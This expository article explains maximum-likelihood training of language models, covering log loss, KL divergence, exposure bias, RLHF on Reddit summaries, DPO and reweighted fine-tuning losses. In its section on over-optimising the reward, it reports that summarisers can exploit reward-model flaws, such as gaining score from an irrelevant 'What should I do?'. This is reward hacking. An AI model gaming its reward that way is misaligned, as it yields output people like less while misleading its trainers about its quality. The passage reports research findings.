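# Maximum-likelihood training of language models: its known failures and the proposed fixes

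## How maximum-likelihood training works and where it can fail

A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible continuation of a passage is. Software can use these probabilities to generate text by choosing one continuation after another. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters, often billions of numbers, to make a very large body of human-written text as probable as possible. This way of choosing parameters is called maximum likelihood. Developers often follow pretraining with supervised fine-tuning, which applies the same procedure to a smaller set of demonstrations. These are example outputs, usually written by people, such as summaries of articles or answers to questions.

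Maximum-likelihood training adjusts a model to make human text probable. Researchers have known since at least the mid-2010s that this goal differs from producing good text, though the two overlap enough for the method to work.

### Predicting one token at a time

Language models work on tokens, units of text that may be a word or part of a word. A typical vocabulary holds between ten thousand and a hundred thousand of them, according to Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*. No program could list a probability for every possible text, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 different texts of a hundred tokens. The chain rule of probability gets round the problem. It splits the probability of a text into a product of conditional probabilities, one for each token given the tokens before it:

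P(w₁, w₂, …, w_T) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(w_T | w₁, …, w_T−1)

At each position, the model therefore has to produce only 50,000 probabilities, one for each possible next token. The factorisation is exact, so a model that got every next-token distribution right would also get the distribution over whole texts right.

Training works with logarithms because products of many small numbers are awkward to handle. The log loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. If a model gives the three tokens of "The cat sat" probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1, the text has probability 0.04. The three losses are 0.69, 0.22 and 2.30, and their sum, 3.22, is minus the logarithm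 of 0.04. Minimising the summed log loss over a body of text is therefore the same as maximising the probability of that text.

The average loss per token is the cross-entropy, which is 1.07 here. Its exponential is the perplexity, which is 2.9 here. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens, so lower is better.

With logarithms to base 2, log loss is also the number of bits that an ideal compression program needs to store the text using the model's predictions. In *Compression and Intelligence*, Greene (2026) compressed a megabyte of English news articles from 2026 with Qwen3, a family of open-weight models released before the articles appeared. The standard compression tool gzip needed 3.03 bits per byte of text, while the smallest Qwen3 model needed 0.80 and a model with 14 billion parameters needed 0.60. These figures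 exclude the considerable space that the models themselves take up.

During training, the model predicts each token from the true preceding text, a practice called teacher forcing. If the corpus contains "The cat sat" and the model strongly favoured "dog" after "The", its next prediction still starts from "The cat". Schmidt (2019), in *Generalization in Generation*, points out that teacher forcing follows directly from maximum likelihood and the chain rule, whose conditional probabilities refer to the real text. It also makes training fast. Because the whole text is available in advance, a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, can compute its predictions for all positions in one pass. Generating a text of 500 tokens, by contrast, takes 500 passes, since each token has to exist before the model can condition on it.

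When generating text, the model supplies a probability distribution over the next token, and a separate decoding procedure picks the token. Plain sampling draws each token with the probability the model gave it, while greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Most deployed systems do something in between, such as adjusting the temperature, which sharpens or flattens the distribution, or using nucleus sampling, which discards the improbable tail and draws from the rest.

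One practical reason to cut off the tail is that the function that produces the probabilities never outputs an exact zero, so every token in the vocabulary remains possible at every step. In Aboulalaâ's example, implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability. Over 500 tokens, the chance of never drawing one is about one in four million.

### Forward and reverse KL divergence

Log loss can be divided into a part that training can remove and a part that it cannot. Write P for the distribution of human text and Q for the model's distribution. The expected log loss is the average of −log Q(x) over texts x drawn from P. Adding and subtracting log P(x) inside that average gives

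expected log loss = H(P) + KL(P‖Q)

where H(P) = −Σ P(x) log P(x) and KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)].

The entropy H(P) measures the unpredictability of the text itself. A sentence can usually continue in several acceptable ways, and even an ideal model could not predict with certainty which one the writer chose. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the data to the model, which is never negative and is zero only when Q equals P. Since the entropy does not depend on the model, lowering the loss means lowering the divergence.

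Nobody knows the entropy of human text exactly. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) estimates it at about 0.71 bits per byte for one collection of texts, from the lowest average loss that any model in the study reached. This is therefore an upper bound. Entropy also varies between texts, and Greene's news articles fell below this figure.

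KL divergence is not symmetric. The equation above uses the forward version, which averages over what people write and becomes enormous if the model gives almost no probability to something that occurs in the data. Text that nobody would write affects it only indirectly, by taking probability away from real text. The reverse divergence, KL(Q‖P), averages over what the model produces. It increases comparatively little when the model leaves out part of the data, but becomes enormous if the model produces something absent from the data.

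The choice of direction matters only for a model too small to fit all the data, because both divergences are zero when the model matches the data exactly. Suppose a corpus consists of two-word texts, half of them "New York" and half "Los Angeles", and a model has to choose the second word without regard to the first. The best it can do under each divergence is as follows.

| Text | Share in the data | Model with lowest forward KL | Model with lowest reverse KL |
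|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| Los Angeles | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| New Angeles | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Los York | 0% | 25% | 0% |

Maximum likelihood yields the forward solution, which covers both cities but produces nonsense half the time. The reverse solution avoids nonsense entirely but never produces Los Angeles (by symmetry, it could equally have dropped New York). The minimised divergence is log 2 in both columns, so neither model is closer to the data by any neutral measure.

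*How (not) to Train your Generative Model* (Huszár, 2015) describes the same pattern for a distribution with several peaks and a model with only one. It argues that likelihood is the wrong objective when the goal is realistic samples, because a person judging generated text asks whether someone might plausibly have written it, and that test resembles reverse KL. But computing reverse KL requires the probability of the model's output under the human distribution, and developers have only samples of human text.

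In *MixCE*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) used an approximation to get around this and fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on a mixture of the two directions. With plain sampling, people preferred the text from these models to text from models fine-tuned by maximum likelihood alone. After the researchers carefully tuned nucleus sampling for each model, the outputs were similar. A good part of the problem in that experiment therefore came from improbable tokens, which a decoding procedure can exclude after training.

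Reverse KL also does not always narrow a distribution. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) studies a student model trained to imitate a teacher model. Reverse KL tends to leave the student with lower entropy than the teacher. The paper's analysis predicts that the student will have higher entropy where the teacher's distribution is nearly flat, but its experiments with large language models did not show this on average.

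### Three failures

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) lists three problems with maximum likelihood as a fine-tuning objective. The objective does not distinguish important errors, such as made-up facts, from unimportant ones, such as the choice between synonyms. It rewards models for putting probability on every human demonstration, including the poor ones. The contexts a model encounters when generating text can also differ from those in training, which can lower quality.

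Maximum-likelihood training can assign the same loss to a harmless change of wording and a serious factual error. Suppose a source text gives a meeting time as Tuesday at 12, and the reference summary reads "Tuesday at noon". One model assigns probability 1 to "Tuesday" but splits its probability evenly between "noon" and "midday". Another splits its probability evenly between "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" but assigns probability 1 to "noon". Both models have a loss of log 2, about 0.69, on the token where they split their probability, even though "midday" is correct and "Wednesday" could cause readers to miss the meeting.

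The equality matters most when a model cannot learn everything. Learning to make either choice correctly lowers the loss by the same 0.69 each time the choice comes up, so learning the more frequent one lowers the total loss more. If a house style that prefers "noon" affects ten texts for every text in which the day is in doubt, learning the style lowers the total loss ten times as much as learning to get the day right.

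**Copying of poor demonstrations.** If 30% of the demonstrations are bad, a model that fits them perfectly produces bad output 30% of the time. The training objective favours this model over one that produces bad output only 1% of the time and otherwise matches the data. The second model produces better text, but its expected log loss is higher than the first model's by 0.3 × log(0.30/0.01) + 0.7 × log(0.70/0.99), or about 0.78 nats per text.

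A share of 30% is plausible. *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* (Kang and Hashimoto, 2020) examined 300 headlines from Gigaword, a standard dataset for training summarisers, and found that 35% contained facts missing from the text a model would have to summarise. One headline gave "Thursday" as the day of a Microsoft software release, but the accompanying sentence mentioned no day. A model can give such a headline a high probability only by learning to add weekdays without evidence.

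These examples also contributed heavily to the objective, with an average log loss of 34.3, against 20.5 for headlines that followed from the text. Kang and Hashimoto therefore train normally at first and then drop the examples with the highest loss. Human raters judged the resulting summaries about as factually accurate as the human-written references. The method relies on bad examples having high loss, so it would not remove common errors that a model predicts easily.

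*Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) introduced the term **exposure bias** for a mismatch between training and use. Under teacher forcing, the context during training is always human text, but in use the model has to continue its own output.

Suppose a model writing directions has produced "Turn left at the". Almost all the probability lies on words like "church" and "lights", but sampling happens to draw "yoghurt". The model must now continue from "Turn left at the yoghurt", a context that appears nowhere in the training data, so no training example ever corrected its prediction there. It extrapolates a distribution from contexts that look similar, and it may well recover. It may also give more probability to a second odd word, which would take the context further from anything a person wrote. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022),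 in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, describe this drift as self-reinforcing.

In a hypothetical example where each token has a 1% chance of being odd, 63% of hundred-token texts contain at least one odd token. If the first odd token appears at position 10 and the chance stays at 1%, the remaining 90 tokens will contain about one more, so little harm follows. If the chance rises to 5% after the first odd token, those 90 tokens will contain four or five more. Perplexity on human text reflects only the 1% chance, because people wrote every context used to measure it. Whether real models behave more like the 1% case or the 5% case is an empirical question on which researchers have disagreed.

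The problem is older than neural text generation. Arora and colleagues show that teacher forcing is a form of behaviour cloning, in which a machine learns to predict an expert's actions in situations the expert encountered. If a self-driving car is trained on data from a careful driver, the data will include many examples of staying in the lane and hardly any of returning to it from the verge.

### The perfect-fit test

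Asking whether each failure would survive a perfect fit to the data helps to sort these failures and judge their remedies. A perfect fit here means that Q equals P, the distribution the texts come from, not that the model has memorised its training set. A model that matched only the training texts would give zero probability to every new text, as Aboulalaâ notes.

A model trained by maximum likelihood copies poor demonstrations even when it fits the data perfectly. If 30% of the data are bad, a perfectly fitted model produces bad outputs 30% of the time, and using a larger model or more data of the same kind only brings the rate closer to 30%. A remedy has to change the data, the objective, or how developers select outputs.

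Treating errors equally does no harm when the model fits the data perfectly. In the meeting example, the two losses of 0.69 can have different origins. If people write "noon" and "midday" equally often, that loss is entropy, and training cannot remove it. The loss from uncertainty about the day is divergence, because the source text determines the day, and a perfect fit would eliminate it. The model would then write the wrong day only as often as the people who wrote the demonstrations did, and those mistakes count as copying.

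Exposure bias also disappears if Q equals P, because text generated by plain sampling then has the same distribution as human text, and so do the contexts the model conditions on as it generates. Schmidt therefore argues that exposure bias is fundamentally a failure to generalise. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) support this in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, proving that errors need not grow with the length of the text when some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the data distribution, but can grow when none does. The second case is the realistic one for a model of limited size trained on a corpus drawn from the whole internet.

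No actual model fits perfectly, and a small remaining divergence doesn't guarantee good samples. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) gives an extreme case, originally about images, in which an excellent model is mixed with noise so that 99% of its samples are worthless. Every real example keeps at least a hundredth of its former probability, so the loss on the whole example rises by at most log 100, or about 4.61 nats. On a text of a thousand tokens, that is less than 0.005 per token, which would be easy to overlook.

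Nobody trains such a mixture on purpose, but it shows that a model can score well on log loss and still generate bad text. After a few words of human text, the noise component becomes so improbable that the mixture continues almost exactly as the excellent model would. Log loss measures how well a model continues human text, and the mixture fails only when it has to start a text on its own.

### What likelihood gets right

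Maximum-likelihood training has lasted because it has large advantages. It is simple, since the loss is a sum over tokens that standard gradient methods can reduce, and a single pass through a text gives a training signal at every position. It needs no labels or judge of quality, so any text can serve as training data. And because forward KL heavily penalizes a model for giving too little probability to text that occurs in the data, a well-trained model tends to give good answers enough probability that repeated sampling can find them, a property called coverage.

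Maximum-likelihood training is also statistically consistent, meaning that with enough data and a sufficiently flexible model it recovers the true distribution. Some training methods that look like obvious improvements lack this property. Log loss is the only score, apart from rescaled versions of it, that depends solely on the probability given to the token that occurred and gives the best average result to a forecaster who reports the true probabilities.

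Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, show that minimizing next-token loss also makes longer stretches of a model's output hard for tests of limited complexity to tell from human text. Their tests take a human-written opening and the next k tokens, and classify those tokens as written by a person or by the model. Any test that did noticeably better than chance could be used to adjust the model and lower its next-token loss. Therefore, if a slightly larger model could not reach a lower loss, the original must pass every test up to a given complexity. The proof covers recurrent networks, an older architecture than the transformer, and assumes that training finds the lowest loss available at each size. The tests also start from human text, so the proof does not cover what happens after a model has been continuing its own output for a long time.

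Cao and Vempala also describe a limit of modelling a document as a series of left-to-right token predictions. A program that can compose a document in any order can easily produce a sentence that begins "The prime factors of 49990139543 are" by picking two primes first and multiplying them. A model that writes from left to right has to factor the number before it can give the first token of the answer its correct probability, and there is no known efficient way to factor large enough numbers.

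## Summarising Reddit posts: likelihood against human preference

Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI listed the three failures of maximum likelihood to explain why they wanted a different training objective. Their 2020 experiment compared two ways of training language models to summarise Reddit posts. Some models learned only by maximum likelihood, from summaries that the posts' authors had written. Others had the same training and then learned from people's judgements about which of two summaries was better. This second step is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it has since become a standard stage in training large language models.

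### Posts and comparisons

Reddit users often add a short summary to a long post and mark it "TL;DR", for "too long; didn't read". A public dataset holds about three million such posts, so there were plenty of demonstrations. The team removed duplicates, posts from forums that outsiders would struggle to follow, and posts with summaries shorter than 24 or longer than 48 tokens. This left 123,169 posts, roughly two thirds of them about relationships.

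At the time, researchers more often trained summarisers on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, but the reference summaries in that dataset were weak. Paid labellers rated them 5.54 on average on a seven-point scale, and rated the first three sentences of the article, copied word for word, 6.23. Part of that difference came from length. The team also examined 143 comparisons and found 20 in which the copied sentences scored at least three points higher than the reference. Of those 20 references, 13 left out a key point and 10 contained information absent from the article. News editors had often written these "highlights" for readers who had already seen the headline. A model that imitated them perfectly would have made the same omissions and unsupported additions.

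The labellers made 64,832 comparisons between pairs of summaries of the Reddit posts. Before reading the post, they wrote down what they took each summary to mean. They then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better. The summaries came from the Reddit authors, models trained by maximum likelihood, and earlier versions of the feedback-trained models.

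Judgements of this kind are noisy. On pairs of summaries from one small supervised model, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Across the training data, labellers agreed with each other on 72% of pairs. Taking the majority vote of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually collected one judgement per pair so that it could cover more pairs.

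### From comparisons to a reward

The team used the comparisons to train a reward model, which reads a post and a summary and outputs one number for the summary's quality. It started as a copy of the supervised model with an extra output layer. For a post x, a preferred summary y₊ and a rejected summary y₋, the loss is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

The function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. If the preferred summary scores one point higher, the reward model gives the labeller's choice a probability of 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31. This is ordinary log loss, so the reward model, like the summariser, is trained by maximum likelihood, but to predict people's choices instead of their words.

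In the last stage, the summariser wrote summaries of its own, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusted the summariser to make high-scoring summaries more probable. The full reward was

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)]

Here π is the model in training and π_SFT is the supervised model it started from. The second term is a penalty that grows as π gives a summary more probability relative to π_SFT. Averaged over the model's own summaries, the log ratio is the reverse KL divergence from the supervised model. Developers can compute this divergence, unlike reverse KL against human text, because both probabilities come from models.

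The penalty has two purposes. It discourages the model from always producing the same kind of summary, and it keeps the summaries close to those on which the reward model learned to judge quality. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the exact solution for a model flexible enough to represent any distribution:

π*(y|x) = π_SFT(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

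where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. The best model under the penalty is therefore the supervised model with its probabilities reweighted by the reward. Stiennon and colleagues set β to 0.05 in their main runs, which is a light penalty. At that setting, a summary that scores 0.1 higher than another gains a factor of e², or about 7, in relative probability, although a labeller would prefer it only 52.5% of the time.

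The final 6.7-billion-parameter model diverged from its supervised starting point by 14 nats. For a 40-token summary, this means it typically gave each token it wrote about 1.4 times the probability the supervised model would have given.

This procedure addresses all three failures. The reward applies to the whole summary, so one wrong word can lower it more than several harmless changes of phrasing. Poor summaries lose comparisons, so training does not reward the model for copying them. The model also trains on text it has generated. However, there is only one reward per summary, and it does not show which words raised or lowered it. Other methods give tokens unequal weight in the likelihood loss, or use a teacher model to score each token of the student's text.

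### Results

Labellers preferred summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter feedback model to the Reddit posters' own summaries 61% of the time. For a supervised model ten times its size, the figure was 43%. For the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model it was about 70%, and labellers gave 45% of that model's summaries the top mark of seven for overall quality. They gave the same mark to 20% of summaries from the supervised model of the same size and 23% of the posters' own. The feedback models also did better on accuracy, coherence and especially coverage, which is how much of the post's important information a summary includes.

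A model that exactly matched the distribution of the reference summaries would win half of its comparisons against them under plain sampling. The supervised model may therefore fall short of 50% because it fits that distribution imperfectly, but even perfect imitation would not reach win rates of 61% and 70%. The 50% dividing line is only approximate because the team used greedy decoding for all models, which produced better summaries than plain sampling.

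Some of the gain came from length, because labellers tended to favour longer summaries and the feedback models had learned to write close to the upper limit. Stiennon and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted labellers' choices from the source of each summary and the ratio of the lengths, then used it to estimate preferences at equal length. The larger feedback model was still preferred to the references about 65% of the time. Length explained about a third of its advantage over the supervised model of the same size.

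The improvement carried over to news articles, which the feedback models had not been trained to summarise. The larger feedback model scored 5.25 out of seven on the CNN and Daily Mail articles, against 4.41 for the supervised model trained on the same Reddit posts. A supervised model of the same size trained on news summaries scored 5.40, but its summaries were about 70% longer.

The team also tested likelihood as a measure of quality. They took pairs of summaries written by the same model and checked how often a labeller preferred the one with the higher log probability.

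| Model that wrote both summaries | Log probability under the 6.7B supervised model | 6.7B reward model | Another labeller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B supervised | 61.9% | 70.8% | 68.6% |
| 6.7B supervised | 54.3% | 69.7% | 70.8% |
| 6.7B feedback | 47.3% | 62.3% | 60.4% |

Log probability gave some information about which of the weakest model's summaries labellers preferred, but no useful information about the best model's. The reward model agreed with labellers about as often as they agreed with each other. Length again accounts for part of the difference, since every extra token lowers a text's log probability. Log probability favoured the shorter summary in roughly seven pairs out of ten, while labellers slightly preferred longer ones.

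The reward model's scores also distinguished serious errors from trivial ones, at least in some cases. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, which made the facts wrong but kept most of the words, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time.

### What the experiment cannot separate

The feedback models had a different objective from the supervised models and trained on their own text. They also drew on thousands of hours of work by trained labellers, while the supervised models had only what Reddit users had typed. Because the models differed in all these ways at once, the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from fixing each of the three failures.

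A fairer comparison would have been with a supervised model trained on good summaries that the same labellers had spent the same number of hours writing. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge this but say it would have cost too much. Without that comparison, better demonstrations remain a possible explanation for part of the gain. Training the larger model with reinforcement learning also took a lot of compute, about 320 GPU-days.

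Human preference is also a proxy for quality. In one case, a woman planning her wedding wrote that she feared crying in front of her future mother-in-law while trying on dresses, because her own mother had left when she was 14. One summary wrongly said she was unsure whether to try on dresses. The other was accurate but missed the main point of the post. Four labellers chose the inaccurate summary and three chose the other. The researchers picked this example to show how accuracy and coverage can conflict. A reward model trained on such votes learns whatever trade-off the labellers made.

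### Over-optimising the reward

A reward model introduces errors because it is trained on a limited number of comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues trained several summarisers against an earlier version of their reward model, varying the strength of the penalty for diverging from the supervised model. Labellers liked the summaries more after light optimisation, but with further optimisation their preference fell while the predicted quality kept rising. These summarisers diverged from the supervised model by up to about 250 nats, compared with 14 nats for the final model.

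In tests, the finished reward models had weaknesses that a summariser could exploit. When people improved a summary by shortening it, the larger model scored the improved version higher only 63% of the time, whereas other people preferred it 76% of the time. On posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, the smaller model usually scored a reference summary higher after the researchers added an irrelevant "What should I do?" to the end. Many posts in the training data ask for advice, so good summaries probably often included the phrase.

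ROUGE, an automatic score that counts the words a summary shares with a human reference, has the same weakness as the learned reward and fared worse. The team generated many summaries of each post and kept the one with the highest score. Selecting by ROUGE stopped improving quality sooner than selecting by the reward model, and at a much lower level.

### Why a detour through a reward model can help

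Developers can also fit a language model to human comparisons without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the exact solution given above. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, set out the derivation. Solving that equation for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

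The term with Z(x) is the same for every summary of a post, so it cancels when two summaries are compared. Substituting the rest into the reward model's loss gives

DPO loss = −log σ(β log [π(y₊|x) / π_SFT(y₊|x)] − β log [π(y₋|x) / π_SFT(y₋|x)])

Training with this loss is maximum likelihood on the comparisons. It needs no reinforcement learning and no new samples from the model.

In theory, the longer route should have no advantage. A reward model cannot contain more information about human preferences than the comparisons it learned from, and the summaries that the language model writes during training add no new human judgements. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that both routes lead to the same model under idealised conditions. Every language model implies a reward, which is the log probability it gives to a text, and every reward implies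 a language model. If the available reward models correspond exactly to the available language models and training finds the optimum, it makes no difference which kind a developer fits first.

In practice the choice of route did make a difference. Swamy and colleagues returned to the Reddit task with the open Pythia models and used the DPO loss for both routes, so that the result could not be due to a difference in optimiser. They trained one set of models directly on the human comparisons. For the other set, they sampled 25 summaries per post from the model, ranked them with a reward model trained on the same human comparisons, and paired the best with the worst. The models trained on the ranked samples won more often, as judged by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The gap stayed at 10 to 12 percentage points as the team varied the number of human comparisons.

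Their explanation is that judging a summary is often simpler than writing one. A language model has to choose its first token according to how well every possible continuation would turn out, while a reward model only has to assess the finished text. Cao and Vempala's prime-factor sentence is an extreme case, since writing it requires finding the factors but checking it only requires multiplying them. If simple rewards take fewer examples to learn, learning a reward model first narrows the search to language models that are optimal for some simple reward, whereas DPO has to search among all language models.

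On this account, the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. In one test, the summaries were only two words long and required almost no planning, and the detour improved the win rate by about one percentage point at most. The other test measured quality with ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE. To score a summary by ROUGE-L, a model would need the reference summary, and if it had that, it could write it out. The detour brought no improvement in this test.

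Another of their results suggests that training on a model's own text also matters. When all the original comparisons were between summaries from the supervised model, a round of DPO on that model's reward-ranked samples did about as well as DPO on the original comparisons. The earlier gap therefore disappeared, even though summarising was no easier relative to judging than before. A further round starting from the DPO model still helped. Swamy and colleagues do not rule out that such factors contribute to the gap, but argue that they do not fully explain it.

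Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, dispute the idea that a language model ranks answers poorly because it must also learn to write them. They trained models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Finding such a route is much harder than checking one. A language model trained with a DPO-style loss ranked correct routes above incorrect ones 99.3% of the time on new networks, slightly better than a separate reward model at 98.0%, yet it never generated a correct route. Ranking requires only that correct answers gain probability relative to incorrect ones, so an increase from one in a trillion to one in ten billion can be enough.

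Razin and colleagues instead blame sensitivity to exact wording. They trained both kinds of model to favour answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed, and then paraphrased the answers. The separate reward models still chose correctly every time, while the language models used as reward models were right about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing. On ordinary chat data, separate reward models were also more robust to paraphrase and translation, but they had no general advantage when the subject changed from chat to mathematics or code. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models generalise across different preferences, provides weak evidence that separate reward models generalise better. Four of them averaged between 62 and 70, while a DPO-trained model of similar size used as a reward model averaged 55, but the models had different training data.

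Both explanations fit the ROUGE-L result, because ROUGE-L measures exact wording. The two-word result fits Swamy and colleagues' account better. Razin and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the sensitivity to wording persists even when answers are a single token long, so by their account shortening the summaries should not have removed the gap.

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) supports the claim that rewards can be easier to learn, but also shows when training a separate reward model first gives worse results. In a constructed task where only k of d features affect the reward, the error of a suitable reward model trained on n comparisons is proportional to k log d / n, while DPO's error is proportional to d / n. With 50 relevant features out of 1,000, the numerators are about 345 and 1,000, ignoring constants.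 DPO loses the benefit of the simple reward because it has to learn how each token affects the value of everything that may follow.

However, DPO should do better than reinforcement learning if the language model can represent people's preferences but the reward model is too weak to. Shi and colleagues confirmed this with GPT-2 Large, a small model by current standards. DPO did better when they restricted the reward model, and reinforcement learning did better when they restricted the language model.

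### Preference training in 2025 and 2026

The sequence that Stiennon and colleagues used is still standard. In their October 2026 tutorial, Zeng and colleagues describe it as pretraining, supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, training a reward model on comparisons and then reinforcement learning, with DPO as an established alternative. Demonstrations may now come from a stronger language model as well as from people, and a language model often replaces human raters when developers compare the results. Maximum likelihood still produces the model that preference training then adjusts.

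Standard DPO has a problem that resembles the equal treatment of errors under maximum likelihood. Its loss counts a slight preference for clearer wording the same as a strong preference for a harmless answer over a toxic one. In one of the variants that address this, Amini and colleagues subtract an offset inside σ that grows with the difference in quality, so the model has to separate the two answers further when the difference is large. On Reddit summaries, with the offset set from people's quality ratings, their method beat the human references more often on average than standard DPO did.

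Reinforcement learning is now also used for tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics problems with known solutions. Swamy and colleagues cite OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, two early models that learned to reason at length before answering through reinforcement learning on their own outputs. A correctness check avoids the noise in human comparisons, but it works only when the answer can be verified, and a summary of a Reddit post has no single correct answer.

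## Fine-tuning on mathematics solutions: giving tokens unequal weight

Developers can avoid treating all errors alike, without collecting human preferences, by changing how much each token of a demonstration counts in the loss. Researchers have tested this mainly by fine-tuning models on worked solutions to mathematics problems. A correct solution can be worded in many ways, and a program can check its final answer, but log loss trains the model to reproduce the exact wording of each demonstration.

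In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) compared several losses across eight models, 27 benchmarks and seven domains. Some alternatives did far better than log loss on mathematics. The main alternative made little difference on medical questions and failed completely on a type of puzzle absent from the models' pretraining data.

### A family of losses

Li and colleagues use a formula with one adjustable number, a:

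loss(p) = (1 − p^a) / a

Here p is the probability the model gave to the next token of the demonstration. When a is close to zero, p^a is approximately 1 + a log p, so the formula is close to −log p, the ordinary log loss. When a is 1, the formula becomes 1 − p, the plain-probability loss, which can never exceed 1, whereas log loss has no upper limit.

The losses also differ in how strongly each token affects training. A language model first computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. When the score of the demonstrated token rises slightly, its probability rises at a rate of p(1 − p). The loss falls at a rate of p^(a−1) as p rises. Multiplying the two gives the strength with which training raises the score:

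weight = p^(a−1) × p(1 − p) = p^a (1 − p)

For log loss the weight is 1 − p, which is greatest for the least probable tokens. For the plain-probability loss it is p(1 − p), which peaks at p = 0.5 and falls towards zero on both sides. Li and colleagues also tried a simpler variant that uses log loss but skips every token with a probability below 0.2.

| Probability of the demonstrated token | Weight under log loss | Weight under plain-probability loss | Weight under log loss that skips tokens below 0.2 |
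|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A token with probability 0.01 has about two and a half times the weight of a token with probability 0.6 under log loss, but about one twenty-fourth of its weight under the plain-probability loss.

The change has a drawback, because the plain-probability loss is not lowest when the model matches the data. Suppose people write "noon" 60% of the time and "midday" 40% of the time, and a model writes "noon" with probability q. Its expected loss is 1 − 0.6q − 0.4(1 − q), or 0.6 − 0.2q, which is lowest when q is 1, so the ideal model under this loss would always write "noon". For values of a between 0 and 1, the ideal model gives each token a probability proportional to its true probability raised to the power 1/(1 − a). As well as changing what the model learns, these losses therefore sharpen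 its distribution, with the same effect as sampling from the true distribution at temperature 1 − a. At a = 0.5, for example, the 60 to 40 split becomes 69 to 31.

### Gains on mathematics

Li and colleagues fine-tuned four models on 67,000 problems from NuminaMath-CoT, a public collection of mathematics problems with step-by-step solutions. They then sampled 16 answers to each problem in five test sets and calculated the average percentage correct.

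| Model | Before fine-tuning | Log loss | Plain-probability loss | Log loss that skips tokens below 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.9 | 6.5 | 10.6 | 10.3 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.5 | 11.1 | 19.1 | 18.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.0 | 17.0 | 32.8 | 32.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.2 | 22.7 | 36.5 | 38.2 |

Ordinary fine-tuning improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 2.4 points, while fine-tuning that skipped improbable tokens improved it by 17.9. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American competition, training with log loss reduced the model's accuracy from 6.0% to 2.7%, while training with the plain-probability loss raised it to 8.8%.

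Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, had already obtained almost the same result with Dynamic Fine-Tuning. This method multiplies each token's log loss by the token's probability, which is treated as a constant when computing the gradient. The slope of −log p is −1/p, so multiplying by p gives a slope of −1. The plain-probability loss has the same slope, so the two methods train the model in the same way. Trained this way on 100,000 examples from NuminaMath-CoT, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 37.2%, compared with 23.6% with log loss.

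Wu and colleagues derived their method by comparing fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. They showed that log loss has the same gradient as reinforcement learning in which a sampled solution earns a reward only if it copies the demonstration exactly. That reward is divided by the solution's probability under the model, so it becomes very large when the solution is unlikely. Multiplying by the probability cancels the division.

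The derivation does not fully explain the gains, because it concerns the probability of the whole solution. When Wu and colleagues weighted whole solutions by their probability, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 15.8%, about the same as before fine-tuning. A 400-token solution with a probability of 0.8 per token has a total probability of about 10^−39, so multiplying by it removes nearly all of the training signal. Weighting individual tokens, which changes the balance between tokens within a solution, gave a score of 31.6%.

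In mathematics, many of the tokens that lose weight seem to matter little. Wu and colleagues found that the training tokens with the lowest probabilities after fine-tuning were mostly connecting words and punctuation, such as "the", "let" and commas. A capable model can often calculate the next number, but it cannot reliably predict whether the writer will begin a sentence with "Let" or "Suppose".

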